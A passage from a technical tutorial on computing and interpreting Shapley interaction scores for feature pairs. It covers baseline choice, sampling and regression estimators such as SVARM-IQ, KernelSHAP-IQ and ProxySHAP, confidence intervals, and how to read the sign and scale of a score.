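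Lu proposed the reweighted versions, which give more weight to substitutes that leave the classifier uncertain, because a good substitute should be uninformative about the label. Reweighting improved the results of the padding test, but it is unsuitable for interaction scores. The weight depends on the substitute for the feature whose contribution is being computed, so the same coalition can have different worths for different features. A second difference needs one worth for each coalition. Without that, the difference may no longer be symmetric in the two features.

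All these experiments evaluate Shapley values of single words. They don't establish which replacement gives the most accurate pair scores.

### Checking how far a score depends on the baseline

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions and that studies should report them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods differed in more than their baselines, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a single default setting.

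The analyst should first write down the comparison, for example "Does the model combine income and debt differently for this applicant than for a typical one?" The wording determines the type of baseline. This example requires a reference case or a population because it mentions a typical applicant, while "How much of the information in income is also in debt?" requires the observational game.

The next step is to fix the main baseline and a few plausible alternatives before running the model. In the product example, an analyst who chose the baseline afterwards could report a positive interaction, a negative one or none. It also helps to check some of the mixed inputs at this stage and discard baselines that produce impossible ones.

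The analyst then computes the score with each baseline, keeping that baseline the same throughout the calculation. For the earlier model $f(x)=x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.5, the results are:

| Baseline | $\phi_1(-2)$ | $\phi_1(+2)$ | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Reference (2, 0) | −1 | −3 | −2 |
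| Average over the data (interventional) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Draw given the present feature (observational) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The report should give the main score and the range over the alternatives, which here is −2 to 3. It should list the observational score on a separate line, because that score measures something different.

The analyst should explain any change of sign between baselines. Here, the score is negative when exactly one of the reference's features is above its value in the input, which is true of about 19 per cent of the population. The analyst can report that the interaction is positive compared with most cases and negative compared with cases that are higher on only one feature. If no such pattern explains the change, the analyst should give the sign for each baseline and not describe the interaction as positive or negative overall.

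## Estimating the score from a limited number of model runs

An analyst who can run the model on every coalition can calculate the scores exactly. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, including the empty one, and the worths of these coalitions are enough to calculate every conditional and unconditional value and all three scores for each of the 45 pairs. The exact score of a single pair already requires all 1,024 coalitions, because each pair has 256 second differences and each difference uses four separate coalitions. Scoring the other 44 pairs therefore requires no more runs.

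The number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature. At one run per second, running every coalition takes 17 minutes for ten features, 12 days for twenty and 34 years for thirty. Averaging over 100 reference cases multiplies these times by 100. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) ran every coalition only for games with at most 25 features, or about 34 million coalitions.

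### Where exact computation is feasible

*Approximating the Shapley Value and Shapley Interactions* (Kolpaczki, 2025) states that computing Shapley values is NP-hard unless the worths obey drastic restrictions. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that fast exact algorithms exist for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that sum the outputs of many trees, when the game uses a single reference input or the interventional average. For the same models, computing exact values for the observational game is NP-hard when the distribution comes from a data set. For neural networks and ensembles in which each tree votes for a class, exact computation is hard even with a single reference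 input.

These results are about the values of single features, but pair scores are no easier to compute in general. Feature $i$'s removal losses add up to $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-\phi_i(N)$, so a fast algorithm for the losses would also give $\phi_i(N)$. The same argument applies to the presence gains, which have a similar total. For the Shapley interaction index, we can add a switch to the game, a player without which every coalition is worth 0. Feature $i$'s value is then 0 without the switch and $\phi_i(N)$ with it, so the index of $i$ and the switch is $\phi_i(N)$.

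A random sample can still approximate the score well, because its accuracy depends on how much the second differences vary and not directly on how many there are.

### Sampling one pair

To estimate the score of features $i$ and $j$:

1. Draw a size $s$ from 0 to $n-2$.
2. Draw a random set $S$ of $s$ features from the other $n-2$.
3. Run the model on $S$, $S\cup\{i\}$, $S\cup\{j\}$ and $S\cup\{i,j\}$, and calculate $\Delta_{ij}(S)$.
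4. Repeat these steps and average the second differences.

The probability of each size determines which score the average estimates. These probabilities follow from the weights in the formulas for the three scores.

| Score | Probability of size $s$ | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, $\phi_i(+j)-\phi_i(-j)$ | $1/(n-1)$ | none |
| Removal loss, $\phi_i(N)-\phi_i(-j)$ | $2(s+1)/(n(n-1))$ | halve the average |
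| Presence gain, $\phi_i(+j)-\phi_i(N)$ | $2(n-s-1)/(n(n-1))$ | halve the average |

The last two averages need halving because the weights of those scores sum to one half.

In the running example, features 1 and 2 have a second difference of 20 at size 0 and 30 at size 1. For the index, the two sizes are equally likely, so the average tends to 25. For the loss, size 1 is twice as likely as size 0, so the average tends to 26.67, and half of that is 13.33. For the gain, size 0 is twice as likely as size 1, so the average tends to 23.33, and half of that is 11.67.

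One sample is enough to estimate all three scores. If the analyst draws sizes uniformly, the plain average of the second differences estimates the index. Multiplying each second difference by $(s+1)/n$ before averaging estimates the loss, and multiplying it by $(n-s-1)/n$ estimates the gain. The two factors sum to 1, so the estimated loss and gain always add up to the estimated index. The same sample also estimates the Faith-Shap score if the factor is $6(s+1)(n-s-1)/(n(n+1))$.

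Reweighting does add some unnecessary error. If every second difference is 10, a single draw gives the index exactly, but the estimated loss still depends on which sizes happen to come up. To avoid this, the analyst can first calculate the average second difference $m_s$ for each size and then combine these averages with their exact weights:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\frac{m_s}{n-1},\qquad L_{ij}=\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\frac{(s+1)\,m_s}{n(n-1)},\qquad G_{ij}=\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\frac{(n-s-1)\,m_s}{n(n-1)}.$$

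The averages $m_s$ are also the figures to report when the three scores disagree in sign. For the smallest and largest coalition sizes, running every coalition often takes fewer model runs than sampling. With ten features, sizes 0, 1, 7 and 8 have only 18 second differences in total, so 72 runs give four of the nine averages exactly.

### Why the four runs should share a coalition

An analyst could use ordinary Shapley software to estimate $\phi_i(N)$ and $\phi_i(-j)$ separately and subtract one from the other, but this wastes runs because the random errors of the two estimates don't cancel.

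In the model $f(x)=10x_1x_3+20x_2$, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, features 1 and 2 do not interact. Feature 1 contributes 10 if feature 3 is present and 0 otherwise, and each case has a probability of one half, with or without feature 2 in the game. If an analyst estimates feature 1's value with feature 2 and its value without feature 2 from 100 random contributions each, which takes 400 runs in total, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.71, although the true difference is zero. If the analyst instead uses the 400 runs to compute 100 second differences, each is exactly zero.

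A second difference measures feature 1's contribution with and without feature 2 alongside the same set $S$, so the effect of feature 3 cancels. For the same reason, all four runs should use the same reference case to fill in absent features. Sharing $S$ makes the estimate noisier than using separate sets only if the coalitions that raise feature 1's contribution when feature 2 is present tend to lower it when feature 2 is absent.

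### When the model's output is random

A language model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same prompt. If each run has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the second difference has variance $4\sigma^2$, because the variances of the four runs add whether their outputs are added or subtracted.

For a yes/no outcome with a probability near 50 per cent, one run has a variance of 0.25, so a second difference has a variance of 1. The average of $m$ second differences then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m}$:

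| Standard error | Sets of four runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

With a standard error of 0.05, an interaction of ten percentage points is only just distinguishable from zero. Measuring a feature's average contribution takes only two runs at a time, with a variance of $2\sigma^2$, so 400 runs are enough for a standard error of 0.05. An interaction takes four times as many runs for the same precision, and 16 times as many if it is half the size of the contribution and the analyst wants the same relative precision.

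The table leaves out the variation between coalitions. If the true second differences have variance $\tau^2$ across the sets $S$, the average has variance $(\tau^2+4\sigma^2)/m$. With $\tau=0.5$, a standard error of 0.05 requires 500 groups of four runs instead of 400. Drawing a new $S$ each time is better than repeating the same one, because repetition reduces only the noise.

A small designed experiment is an exception because it can include every coalition. With three factors there are eight coalitions, and running each one 200 times, for 1,600 runs in total, gives the index for each of the three pairs a standard error of 0.05.

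If the model's developer provides the probability of "yes", the analyst can also avoid the noise by using that probability as the output instead of sampling answers.

### Updating every pair with each run

Sampling each pair separately takes many model runs when there are many pairs. One alternative is to draw random orders of arrival and compute a second difference for each pair of neighbours in the order. With ten features, each order takes 20 runs and updates nine of the 45 pairs. In *SVARM-IQ*, Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) criticise this method because each order updates so few pairs.

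SVARM-IQ updates its estimates for every pair with every run. Any coalition contains both members of a given pair, only the first, only the second or neither. For each pair, SVARM-IQ keeps a separate average of the worths in each of these four cases, for each number of other features present. To estimate $m_s$, it adds the averages for "both" and "neither" and subtracts the other two. It applies the weights of the chosen index only at the end, so the same runs can be used to compute any of the three scores. Like the method above, it runs the model on all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes when the budget allows.

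The disadvantage is that the four averages come from different coalitions, so the effect of feature 3 in the model $10x_1x_3+20x_2$ would no longer cancel exactly. SVARM-IQ is therefore better for finding the important pairs among many, and matched sets of four are better for measuring one pair precisely.

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a way to use every run for every pair. The method multiplies each worth by a weight that depends on the pair and averages the products. It also estimates each score's variance, which is useful for confidence intervals. But Thies and colleagues point out that this variance grows with the square of the worths. If the outputs are large and the interactions small, most of the runs go towards averaging out the outputs.

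### Fitting scores by regression

KernelSHAP-IQ uses the fact that the Shapley values and the pairwise indices both solve least-squares problems. It runs the model on a random sample of coalitions and fits one number per feature, as the older method KernelSHAP does, to estimate the Shapley values. It then subtracts the fitted values from the observed worths and fits the pair scores to what is left. The resulting approximation for a coalition $T$ is

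$$\hat v(T)=\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i(N)-\tfrac12\sum_{\text{pairs split by }T}I_{ij},$$

where $T$ splits a pair if it contains exactly one of the two features.

When fitting the pair scores, the method gives a very large weight to coalitions that contain or lack at most one feature. A coalition of any other size $t$ gets a weight of $1/\binom{n-4}{t-2}$. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that with these weights and at least four features, the estimates converge to the exact pairwise indices. They make no assumption about the size of the interacting groups.

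They tested the method on models with 8 to 16 features, for which they could compute the exact scores, and on larger synthetic games. On models of bike rentals and Californian house prices, it was clearly more accurate than SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and random orders. On a language model that classified film reviews, SVARM-IQ was about as accurate for pairs. A simpler variant that fits all the scores in a single regression was often more accurate with few runs, but its pair scores do not converge to the exact values, so it is a poor choice for an analyst who plans to keep adding runs.

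Regression becomes impractical when there are many pairs, because the sample must contain at least as many coalitions as there are scores to fit. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, and a thousand have 499,500.

The open-source library shapiq, which Thies and colleagues used for their comparison of methods, computes Shapley interactions and includes KernelSHAP-IQ. Users should check which index the software returns. One option, the $k$-Shapley values, applies Bordt and von Luxburg's correction, which makes the scores add up to the output. If the user requests triples as well as pairs, this correction subtracts half of each three-way score from the score of each pair it contains. In the running example, the score for features 1 and 2 would fall from 25 to 20.

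### Predicting the coalitions that were not run

The analyst can also fit a simple game to the observed worths, use it to predict the rest, and then compute all the conditional values from the complete predicted game. Biologists use this approach when they cannot test every combination of intact and disabled elements.

In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026) fit a game in which groups of more than $k$ features have no dividends. With ten features, this leaves 55 numbers to estimate for $k=2$ and 175 for $k=3$, instead of 1,023. They prove that for $k$ up to 3, the fitted game has the correct Shapley values once the sample includes every coalition, even if larger groups interact in the real model.

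That guarantee does not extend to conditional values. In a game with no interactions among more than two features, the removal loss is always half the index. Applying this rule to feature 1 without feature 2 gives 23.33 − 12.5 = 10.83 instead of the true value of 10. Pelegrina and colleagues cite earlier work in which higher-order interactions were almost absent from explanations of single predictions, so the error may often be small.

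Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije, in *Unlocking the Game*, allow dividends for groups of every size. Because the number of dividends grows exponentially with the number of players, many different sets of dividends fit the same sample, and the method favours the set with the smallest sum of squares. It doesn't have to list every dividend, because the solution needs only one number per sampled coalition. In simulated games, it estimated Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP, especially from small samples.

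Preferring small dividends can create interactions that the data do not support. Suppose a model has two features and the only observed worth is $v(12)=1$. Minimizing the sum of squared dividends assigns 1/3 to each feature and 1/3 to the pair, but an additive model with 1/2 for each feature fits this observation equally well.

### Exact scores for trees

A model that sums the outputs of many decision trees does not require sampling coalitions. With a single reference input, a feature affects the path through a tree only where the input and the reference take different branches. Each leaf (an end point of the tree, with a fixed output) therefore has a set of features that must be present for the model to reach it and a set that must be absent. If the model reaches a leaf with output $c$ only when feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent, that leaf has $a(1)=c$ and $a(12)=-c$, so it adds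 $-c$ to the pair's index.

Thies and colleagues give a formula for each leaf's contribution, and an algorithm adds up these contributions over all leaves and trees. Its running time per pair is proportional to the total size of the trees. The formula starts from dividends, so changing the weight of a $t$-feature group from $1/(t-1)$ to $1/t$ gives the removal loss instead of the index. Two features that never appear on the same path have a score of zero.

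The method requires access to the trees and a model whose output is the sum of the trees' outputs. A majority vote is not a sum, which is why Marzouk and colleagues can prove that the computation is hard for voting ensembles but easy for additive ones.

### Long inputs

A review of 400 words has 79,800 pairs of words, too many for the general methods. Methods for inputs of this length assume that only a few groups matter.

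Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the worths as a sum of terms, one for each group $T$ of features. The term is $+F(T)$ if an even number of the group's members are present and $-F(T)$ if an odd number are. This is a Fourier transform, and the second difference has a simple form in it:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=4\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}(-1)^{|T\cap S|}F(T).$$

Once an analyst knows the important coefficients $F(T)$, every pair score follows without further runs.

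SPEX finds the large coefficients by choosing coalitions in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into bins and adds up those in the same bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. When SPEX changes the coalitions systematically, the sign of that coefficient flips in a sequence that identifies its group of features, much as an error-correcting code identifies a message sent over a noisy line. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the other bins and repeats the search.

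Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients to dividends because noise affects dividends more. The dividend of a group of $t$ features is found by adding and subtracting $2^t$ worths, so if each worth has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the dividend has a noise variance of $2^t\sigma^2$, or $32\sigma^2$ for a group of five. They report that an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice for this reason. Their own algorithm, SPEX, can handle about 1,000 features, and it reproduced language models' outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score features one at a time. It can fail if many groups matter.

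It also needs many runs, about 20,000 for 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by assuming that important large groups contain important smaller ones. They fitted boosted trees to the model's outputs on random coalitions and extracted the Fourier coefficients from the trees. Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

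Their evidence for the assumption comes from 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one feature at a time from each group with one of the largest coefficients, the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients in more than 80 per cent of cases on average. These coefficients were SPEX's estimates, not exact values, but SPEX reproduced over 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The assumption fails for a model that responds only when two words are both present or both absent. Neither word has an effect on average, so splitting a tree on either one alone does not improve its fit.

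Accurate predictions of the output do not guarantee accurate interaction scores. Butler and colleagues tested their predictor on coalitions drawn uniformly from all coalitions. For a text of 400 words, nearly all of these contain between 160 and 240 words. The Shapley interaction index gives every coalition size the same total weight, so about four-fifths of its weight falls on sizes that such a test almost never includes. An analyst who wants this index should fit and test the predictor on coalitions whose sizes are uniformly distributed.

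### Correcting a fitted predictor

ProxySHAP, the method that Thies and colleagues proposed in May 2026, does draw coalition sizes uniformly. It fits boosted trees to the sampled worths and computes the exact pair scores of the trees. By linearity, the error in each score is the score of the leftover game, whose worths are the differences between the model and the trees:

$$I_{ij}(v)=I_{ij}(\hat v)+I_{ij}(v-\hat v).$$

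The method can estimate the last term with the SHAP-IQ formula. If the trees fit well, the formula works better on the leftover game than on the original because the leftover game's worths are smaller.

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with random orders, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX on 54 data sets of tables, images, text and graphs. They report that ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large numbers of runs, often by several orders of magnitude in squared error. Previously, ProxySPEX had been the most accurate with few runs and KernelSHAP-IQ with many.

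Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which favours a method that fits boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the advantage persisted for transformers and graph networks. However, the method's own developers made the comparison, and nobody could check the scores of the largest non-tree models against exact values. A simple regression on features and pairs also beat the boosted-tree method on some data sets.

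The correction can make the estimate worse. For pairs, the upper bound on its variance grows in proportion to the number of features and falls with the number of coalitions sampled. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 features. In larger games, it helped only with more than about 10,000 runs. Without the correction, any error in the trees' fit remains in the estimate, however many coalitions the analyst samples.

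### Confidence intervals and many pairs

If the $m$ second differences for a single pair are independent draws with a standard deviation of $d$, the standard error of their average is $d/\sqrt m$, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that average. The observed $d$ already includes the noise in the outputs and the variation between coalitions.

This interval is misleading if the interaction is rare. If 100 sampled second differences are all zero, their standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width, even though up to about 3 per cent of possible draws could have a non-zero second difference.

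Methods that share runs between pairs or fit a predictor have no such simple formula. The analyst can repeat the procedure with new coalitions and see how much the scores vary, but this won't reveal errors common to every repetition, such as an interaction that the trees always miss. ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and to correct them, so the theoretical bound on its variance does not strictly apply. Using separate coalitions for the correction would fix this, but Thies and colleagues found that reusing the same coalitions makes the estimates substantially more accurate.

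Testing many pairs produces false positives. If none of the 45 pairs among ten features interact, testing each at the 5 per cent level produces 2.25 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 90 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent level by the number of pairs, which reduces the chance of any false positive to at most 5 per cent, even when the pairs share runs. With 45 pairs, the intervals become about 1.7 times as wide, and restoring their original width takes 2.8 times as many runs.

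A less strict option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported interactions. The analyst calculates each pair's p-value (the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true score were zero) and sorts the pairs from smallest to largest p-value. The analyst then finds the last pair whose p-value is at most $0.05k/45$, where $k$ is the pair's rank, and reports that pair and all those before it. The procedure's usual guarantee requires the errors to be independent or positively related, which may not hold when pairs share runs.

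Even after a correction for multiple tests, the highest score in a list is likely to be an overestimate. With a standard error of 0.05 and no real interactions, the largest of 45 independent estimates would typically be about 0.12 from zero. The best remedy is to use some of the runs to screen all the pairs, with a method such as SVARM-IQ or ProxySHAP, and the rest to measure the few selected pairs with new, matched sets of four runs. The correction then needs to cover only the selected pairs.

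## Reading the sign and size of a score

A positive Shapley interaction index means that feature $i$ contributes more, on average, when feature $j$ is present, and a negative index means that it contributes less. Several mechanisms can produce either sign, so the sign alone does not identify what the model does with the two features.

### What produces each sign

The table shows five ways two features can combine. In a game of two features, $\phi_1(-2)$ is $v(1)$ and $\phi_2(-1)$ is $v(2)$, so each row contains all four conditional values.

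| Case | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | $\phi_1(+2)$ | $\phi_2(+1)$ | $\Delta_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only together | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | +10 |
| Redundant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Saturating | 15 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Feature 2 suppresses feature 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| In conflict | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

Some features work only together, such as a username and its password. When features are redundant, either one is enough. With saturation, the output approaches a ceiling, so the second feature can raise it less. One feature can also suppress another, as a mute button silences an alarm but does nothing when there is no alarm. Two features are in conflict if each raises the output alone but they cancel out together.

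The last four rows all have a score of −10, so the score does not distinguish them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) makes this objection to signed interaction scores in general. The conditional values differ between the cases. A redundant feature's contribution falls to zero when the other feature is present, a saturating feature keeps part of its contribution, and a suppressor has no effect unless there is something to suppress.

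Two papers build tests on the same comparison. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) treats a negative index as "suppressive or redundant" and adds a separate redundancy score. That score requires that either feature alone is nearly sufficient and that the pair neither exceeds nor contradicts the stronger feature by much, and only the redundant row meets both conditions. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) compares what each feature contributes when it is added before the other and when it is added after. Its scale runs from −1 for synergy to +1 for perfect redundancy, the reverse of the usual sign convention.

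Coalition values cannot distinguish redundancy from a hard ceiling. The models $\max(10x_1,10x_2)$ and $\min(10x_1+10x_2,\,10)$ have the same coalition values when each feature is either 0 or 1. Setting both features to 0.5 distinguishes them, because the first model then gives 5 and the second gives 10. A third feature can also help, because a ceiling on the whole output limits every feature that raises it, whereas redundancy affects only the features that duplicate each other.

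The labels in the table also apply only when the features raise the output. If two redundant features lower it, with $v(1)=v(2)=v(12)=-10$, their score is −10 + 10 + 10 = +10. The sign also depends on which output the analyst explains. In a two-class classifier, a score of +3 in the log-odds of one class is −3 in the log-odds of the other. An analyst should therefore check whether the features raise or lower the explained output before calling a positive score synergy.

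Experiments that remove features can also cause confusion. If two features work only together, removing either one loses 10 and removing both also loses 10, which is less than the sum of the separate losses. If the features are redundant, removing one loses nothing and removing both loses 10, which is more than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports experiments that removed eight triplets of internal features from a model of single cells. In 94.1 per cent of 5,000 measurements, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper concludes that the features are redundant and that the model contains no gates requiring several of them at once. This reverses the interpretation above. Such gates would produce losses smaller than the sum, so the result cannot rule them out.

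In larger games, the four conditional values are averages over coalitions, and they are still more informative than their difference. In the running example, feature 1's contribution rises from 10 to 35 when feature 2 is present, and feature 2's rises from 25 to 50 when feature 1 is present. Each feature is therefore useful alone and more useful with the other, which can't be inferred from the index of 25.

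### The scale of the output

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", and two features each add 2. Their second difference is always zero in log-odds, but in probability it depends on the log-odds before either feature is added.

| Neither feature | Either one | Both | $\Delta_{12}$ in log-odds | $\Delta_{12}$ in probability |
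|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 |
| 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0 | −0.28 |

Two features that each add 2 to the log-odds do not interact on that scale, but they can interact in probability. Starting from 50 per cent, the first feature raises the probability by 38 points and the second by only 10, because the probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Starting from 1.8 per cent, the second feature has the larger effect. Features can also interact in log-odds but not in probability. If each feature adds 20 percentage points to a starting probability of 50 per cent, the second difference is zero in probability and +0.50 in log-odds.

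Log-odds are the better scale for learning how a classifier of this kind combines evidence. Probability is better if the user acts on the probability itself, for example by multiplying it by the cost of an accident. Anyone reporting a score should state the scale, since two features can interact on one scale but not on the other.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the outputs in the same order. Such a change cannot reverse the direction of a contribution or make a zero contribution non-zero. In the earlier table, feature 2 has no effect when the feature it suppresses is absent and lowers the output when that feature is present, so no rescaling can make its two contributions equal. Saturation is the only one of the four negative cases that a change of scale can remove. A scale that assigns 0, 1 and 2 to the outputs 0, 15 and 20 in the saturating row makes the features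 additive.

The scale also determines what the size of a score means. In the running example, an index of 25 means that feature 1 adds 25 more units of output when feature 2 is present. An index of 0.5 in log-odds means that the presence of feature 2 adds 0.5 to feature 1's contribution on average, so the factor by which feature 1 multiplies the odds becomes about 1.65 times as large. The two scores have no common unit, so ranking them against each other is meaningless.

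### Why zero does not prove independence

Positive and negative contributions can cancel in a feature's Shapley value. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues illustrate this with a university that decides admissions from gender $g$ and department $d$, each equal to 1 or −1. The model is $f=g+d-2gd$, and both features have an average of zero. For an applicant with $g=d=1$, each feature raises the output by 1 when the other is absent and lowers it by 1 when the other is present. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, although changing the applicant's gender would change the decision. The pair's interaction score is −2, which reveals the dependence.

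With a third feature, a pair's positive and negative interactions can also cancel, as they do in a majority vote. They also cancel when the output is 1 if an odd number of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Features 1 and 2 then have a second difference of −2 when feature 3 is absent and +2 when it is present, so their index is zero even though they interact in both cases. This problem is clear without a general theorem, but *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses odd-or-even functions of three inputs in a claimed proof that no single number can represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions together.

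As when the three scores disagree in sign, the remedy is to report the average $m_s$ for each coalition size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, call these averages interactions of different orders, where "order" means the number of other features present. Elsewhere, it usually means the number of features that interact.

Zhang and colleagues also relate these averages to the contributions of individual features. Feature $i$'s average contribution changes by the average of $m_s$ over all its partners when the number of features already present rises from $s$ to $s+1$. In the running example, feature 1 contributes on average 10 to the empty coalition, 20 to a coalition of one and 40 to a coalition of two. The increase from 10 to 20 is the average of its second differences at size zero, 20 and 0, and the increase from 20 to 40 is the average of those at size one, 30 and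 10.

Second differences can still cancel within one size. In the model $x_1x_2x_3-x_1x_2x_4$, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, features 1 and 2 have a second difference of +1 when feature 3 is present without feature 4, −1 when feature 4 is present without feature 3, and 0 when both or neither are present. The average is zero at every size, so the report should also include the spread of the second differences, such as their quartiles.

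### Findings by coalition size

The best-known finding of this kind comes from *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which reported that interactions in neural networks were strong when very few or nearly all other inputs were present, and weak in between. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to transformer models of images and text, and to models of three-dimensional shapes. Interactions were strongest with less than about 10 per cent or more than about 90 per cent of the other inputs present, and weakest near 50 per cent. The pattern was already visible after ten passes through the training data.

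Their explanation is that medium-sized coalitions far outnumber very small or very large ones. During training, the signals from the medium-sized coalitions point in different directions and largely cancel, so the network learns little from them. The proof assumes that the signals average zero. To match the measured curves, they replace the number of inputs in the formula with a much smaller number, on the grounds that networks learn redundant features.

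However, the measure could produce much of this pattern. It averages the second differences over coalitions of one size and only then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative interactions cancel most at the sizes with the most coalitions. Suppose a model assigned an independent random number to every coalition of 16 features. A pair has one second difference at size zero and 3,432 at size seven, so the typical average would be about 59 times smaller at size seven than at size zero. The curve would have the same U-shape even though the model had learned nothing, and it would appear in every architecture at every stage of training. To show that the individual interactions are weak, one would have to take absolute values before averaging, or compare the curve with one from random numbers.

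*Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) hypothesizes that training a network on partly hidden images strengthens its medium-sized interactions. If so, the pattern depends partly on whether a network has learned to handle incomplete inputs, which is another reason for caution.

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, kept the signs and plotted the median and quartiles of the individual second differences. They compared four image classifiers, using the log-odds of the correct class as the output. The curves of absolute strength looked alike for all four, but the signed curves differed. For Swin-T, a transformer model, interactions between neighbouring patches when all other patches were hidden were mostly positive in correctly classified images and mostly negative in misclassified ones. ResNet-18, an older type of network, showed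 no clear difference between the two groups of images.

Sumiyasu and colleagues also tested adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause errors. For ResNet-18, interactions became strongly negative when at least 80 per cent of the image was visible, which they attribute to spurious cooperation between patches. The negative sign fits this explanation, because patches that together favour a wrong class have a negative score for the correct one. For Swin-T, the middle half of the second differences was spread almost evenly across positive and negative values for medium to large coalitions, so averages at those sizes would hide much of the interaction. The samples were small, with 50 images, 200 pairs of nearby patches per image and 100 coalitions per pair at each size.

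### Three-way effects in pair scores

A pair's score includes effects that require a third feature. If $\bar a_p$ is the average dividend of the groups that consist of $i$, $j$ and $p$ other features, the average second difference at size $s$ is

$$m_s=\sum_{p=0}^{s}\binom{s}{p}\,\bar a_p.$$

At size zero, $m_s$ includes only the pair's own dividend. If no group larger than three has a dividend, $m_s$ rises or falls in a straight line as the size grows, with a slope equal to the average three-way dividend. For features 1 and 2 in the running example, it rises from 20 to 30. A curve is evidence that some groups of four or more features have dividends. Zhang and colleagues call $\bar a_p$ "purified" interactions because each one excludes the effects of smaller groups.

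Small three-way effects can add up to a large pair score, because the Shapley interaction index includes half of each three-way dividend. With 20 features, a pair that has no dividend of its own but a dividend of 1 with each of the 18 other features has an index of 9. Someone who saw only the index might conclude that the two features were enough to produce the effect. Computing $m_0$, which takes only four model runs, would correct this mistake.

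Kumar and colleagues proposed Shapley residuals to detect everything a feature's Shapley value leaves out, including interactions among three or more features. For feature $i$, the method lists the change in output for every way of adding one feature to a coalition. It keeps $i$'s contributions and sets the changes due to other features to zero. It then finds the game whose changes best fit this list by least squares. The worth of the full coalition in the fitted game is $i$'s Shapley value, and the errors of the fit form the residual.

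The residual is zero only if $i$ contributes the same amount to every coalition. Its length is the square root of a sum of squares, so positive and negative interactions cannot cancel. With two features, this length is half the absolute value of the second difference. In the odd-or-even example, the residuals are non-zero even though every pair's index is zero.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. The average prediction was 0.24. Knowing only that the light level was 320 raised it to 0.40, and knowing only that the hour was 10 raised it to 0.25, but knowing both lowered it to 0.01. Light therefore contributes +0.16 without the hour and −0.24 with it. These contributions average to a Shapley value of −0.04, which looks negligible, but light's residual has a length of 0.20.

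A feature's residual doesn't identify which others the feature interacts with, but residuals for groups can narrow the search. In $x_1+2x_2x_3$, features 2 and 3 have non-zero residuals, but their residual as a group is zero, so they interact only with each other. The calculation needs the worth of every coalition, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether residuals help people make better decisions about models.

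### Keeping only the positive interactions

Negative interactions lower the Shapley values of single features, and Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, regard this as a fault. They write the Shapley value as a solo effect plus weighted interactions, which are the presence gains:

$$\phi_i(N)=v(\{i\})+\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}.$$

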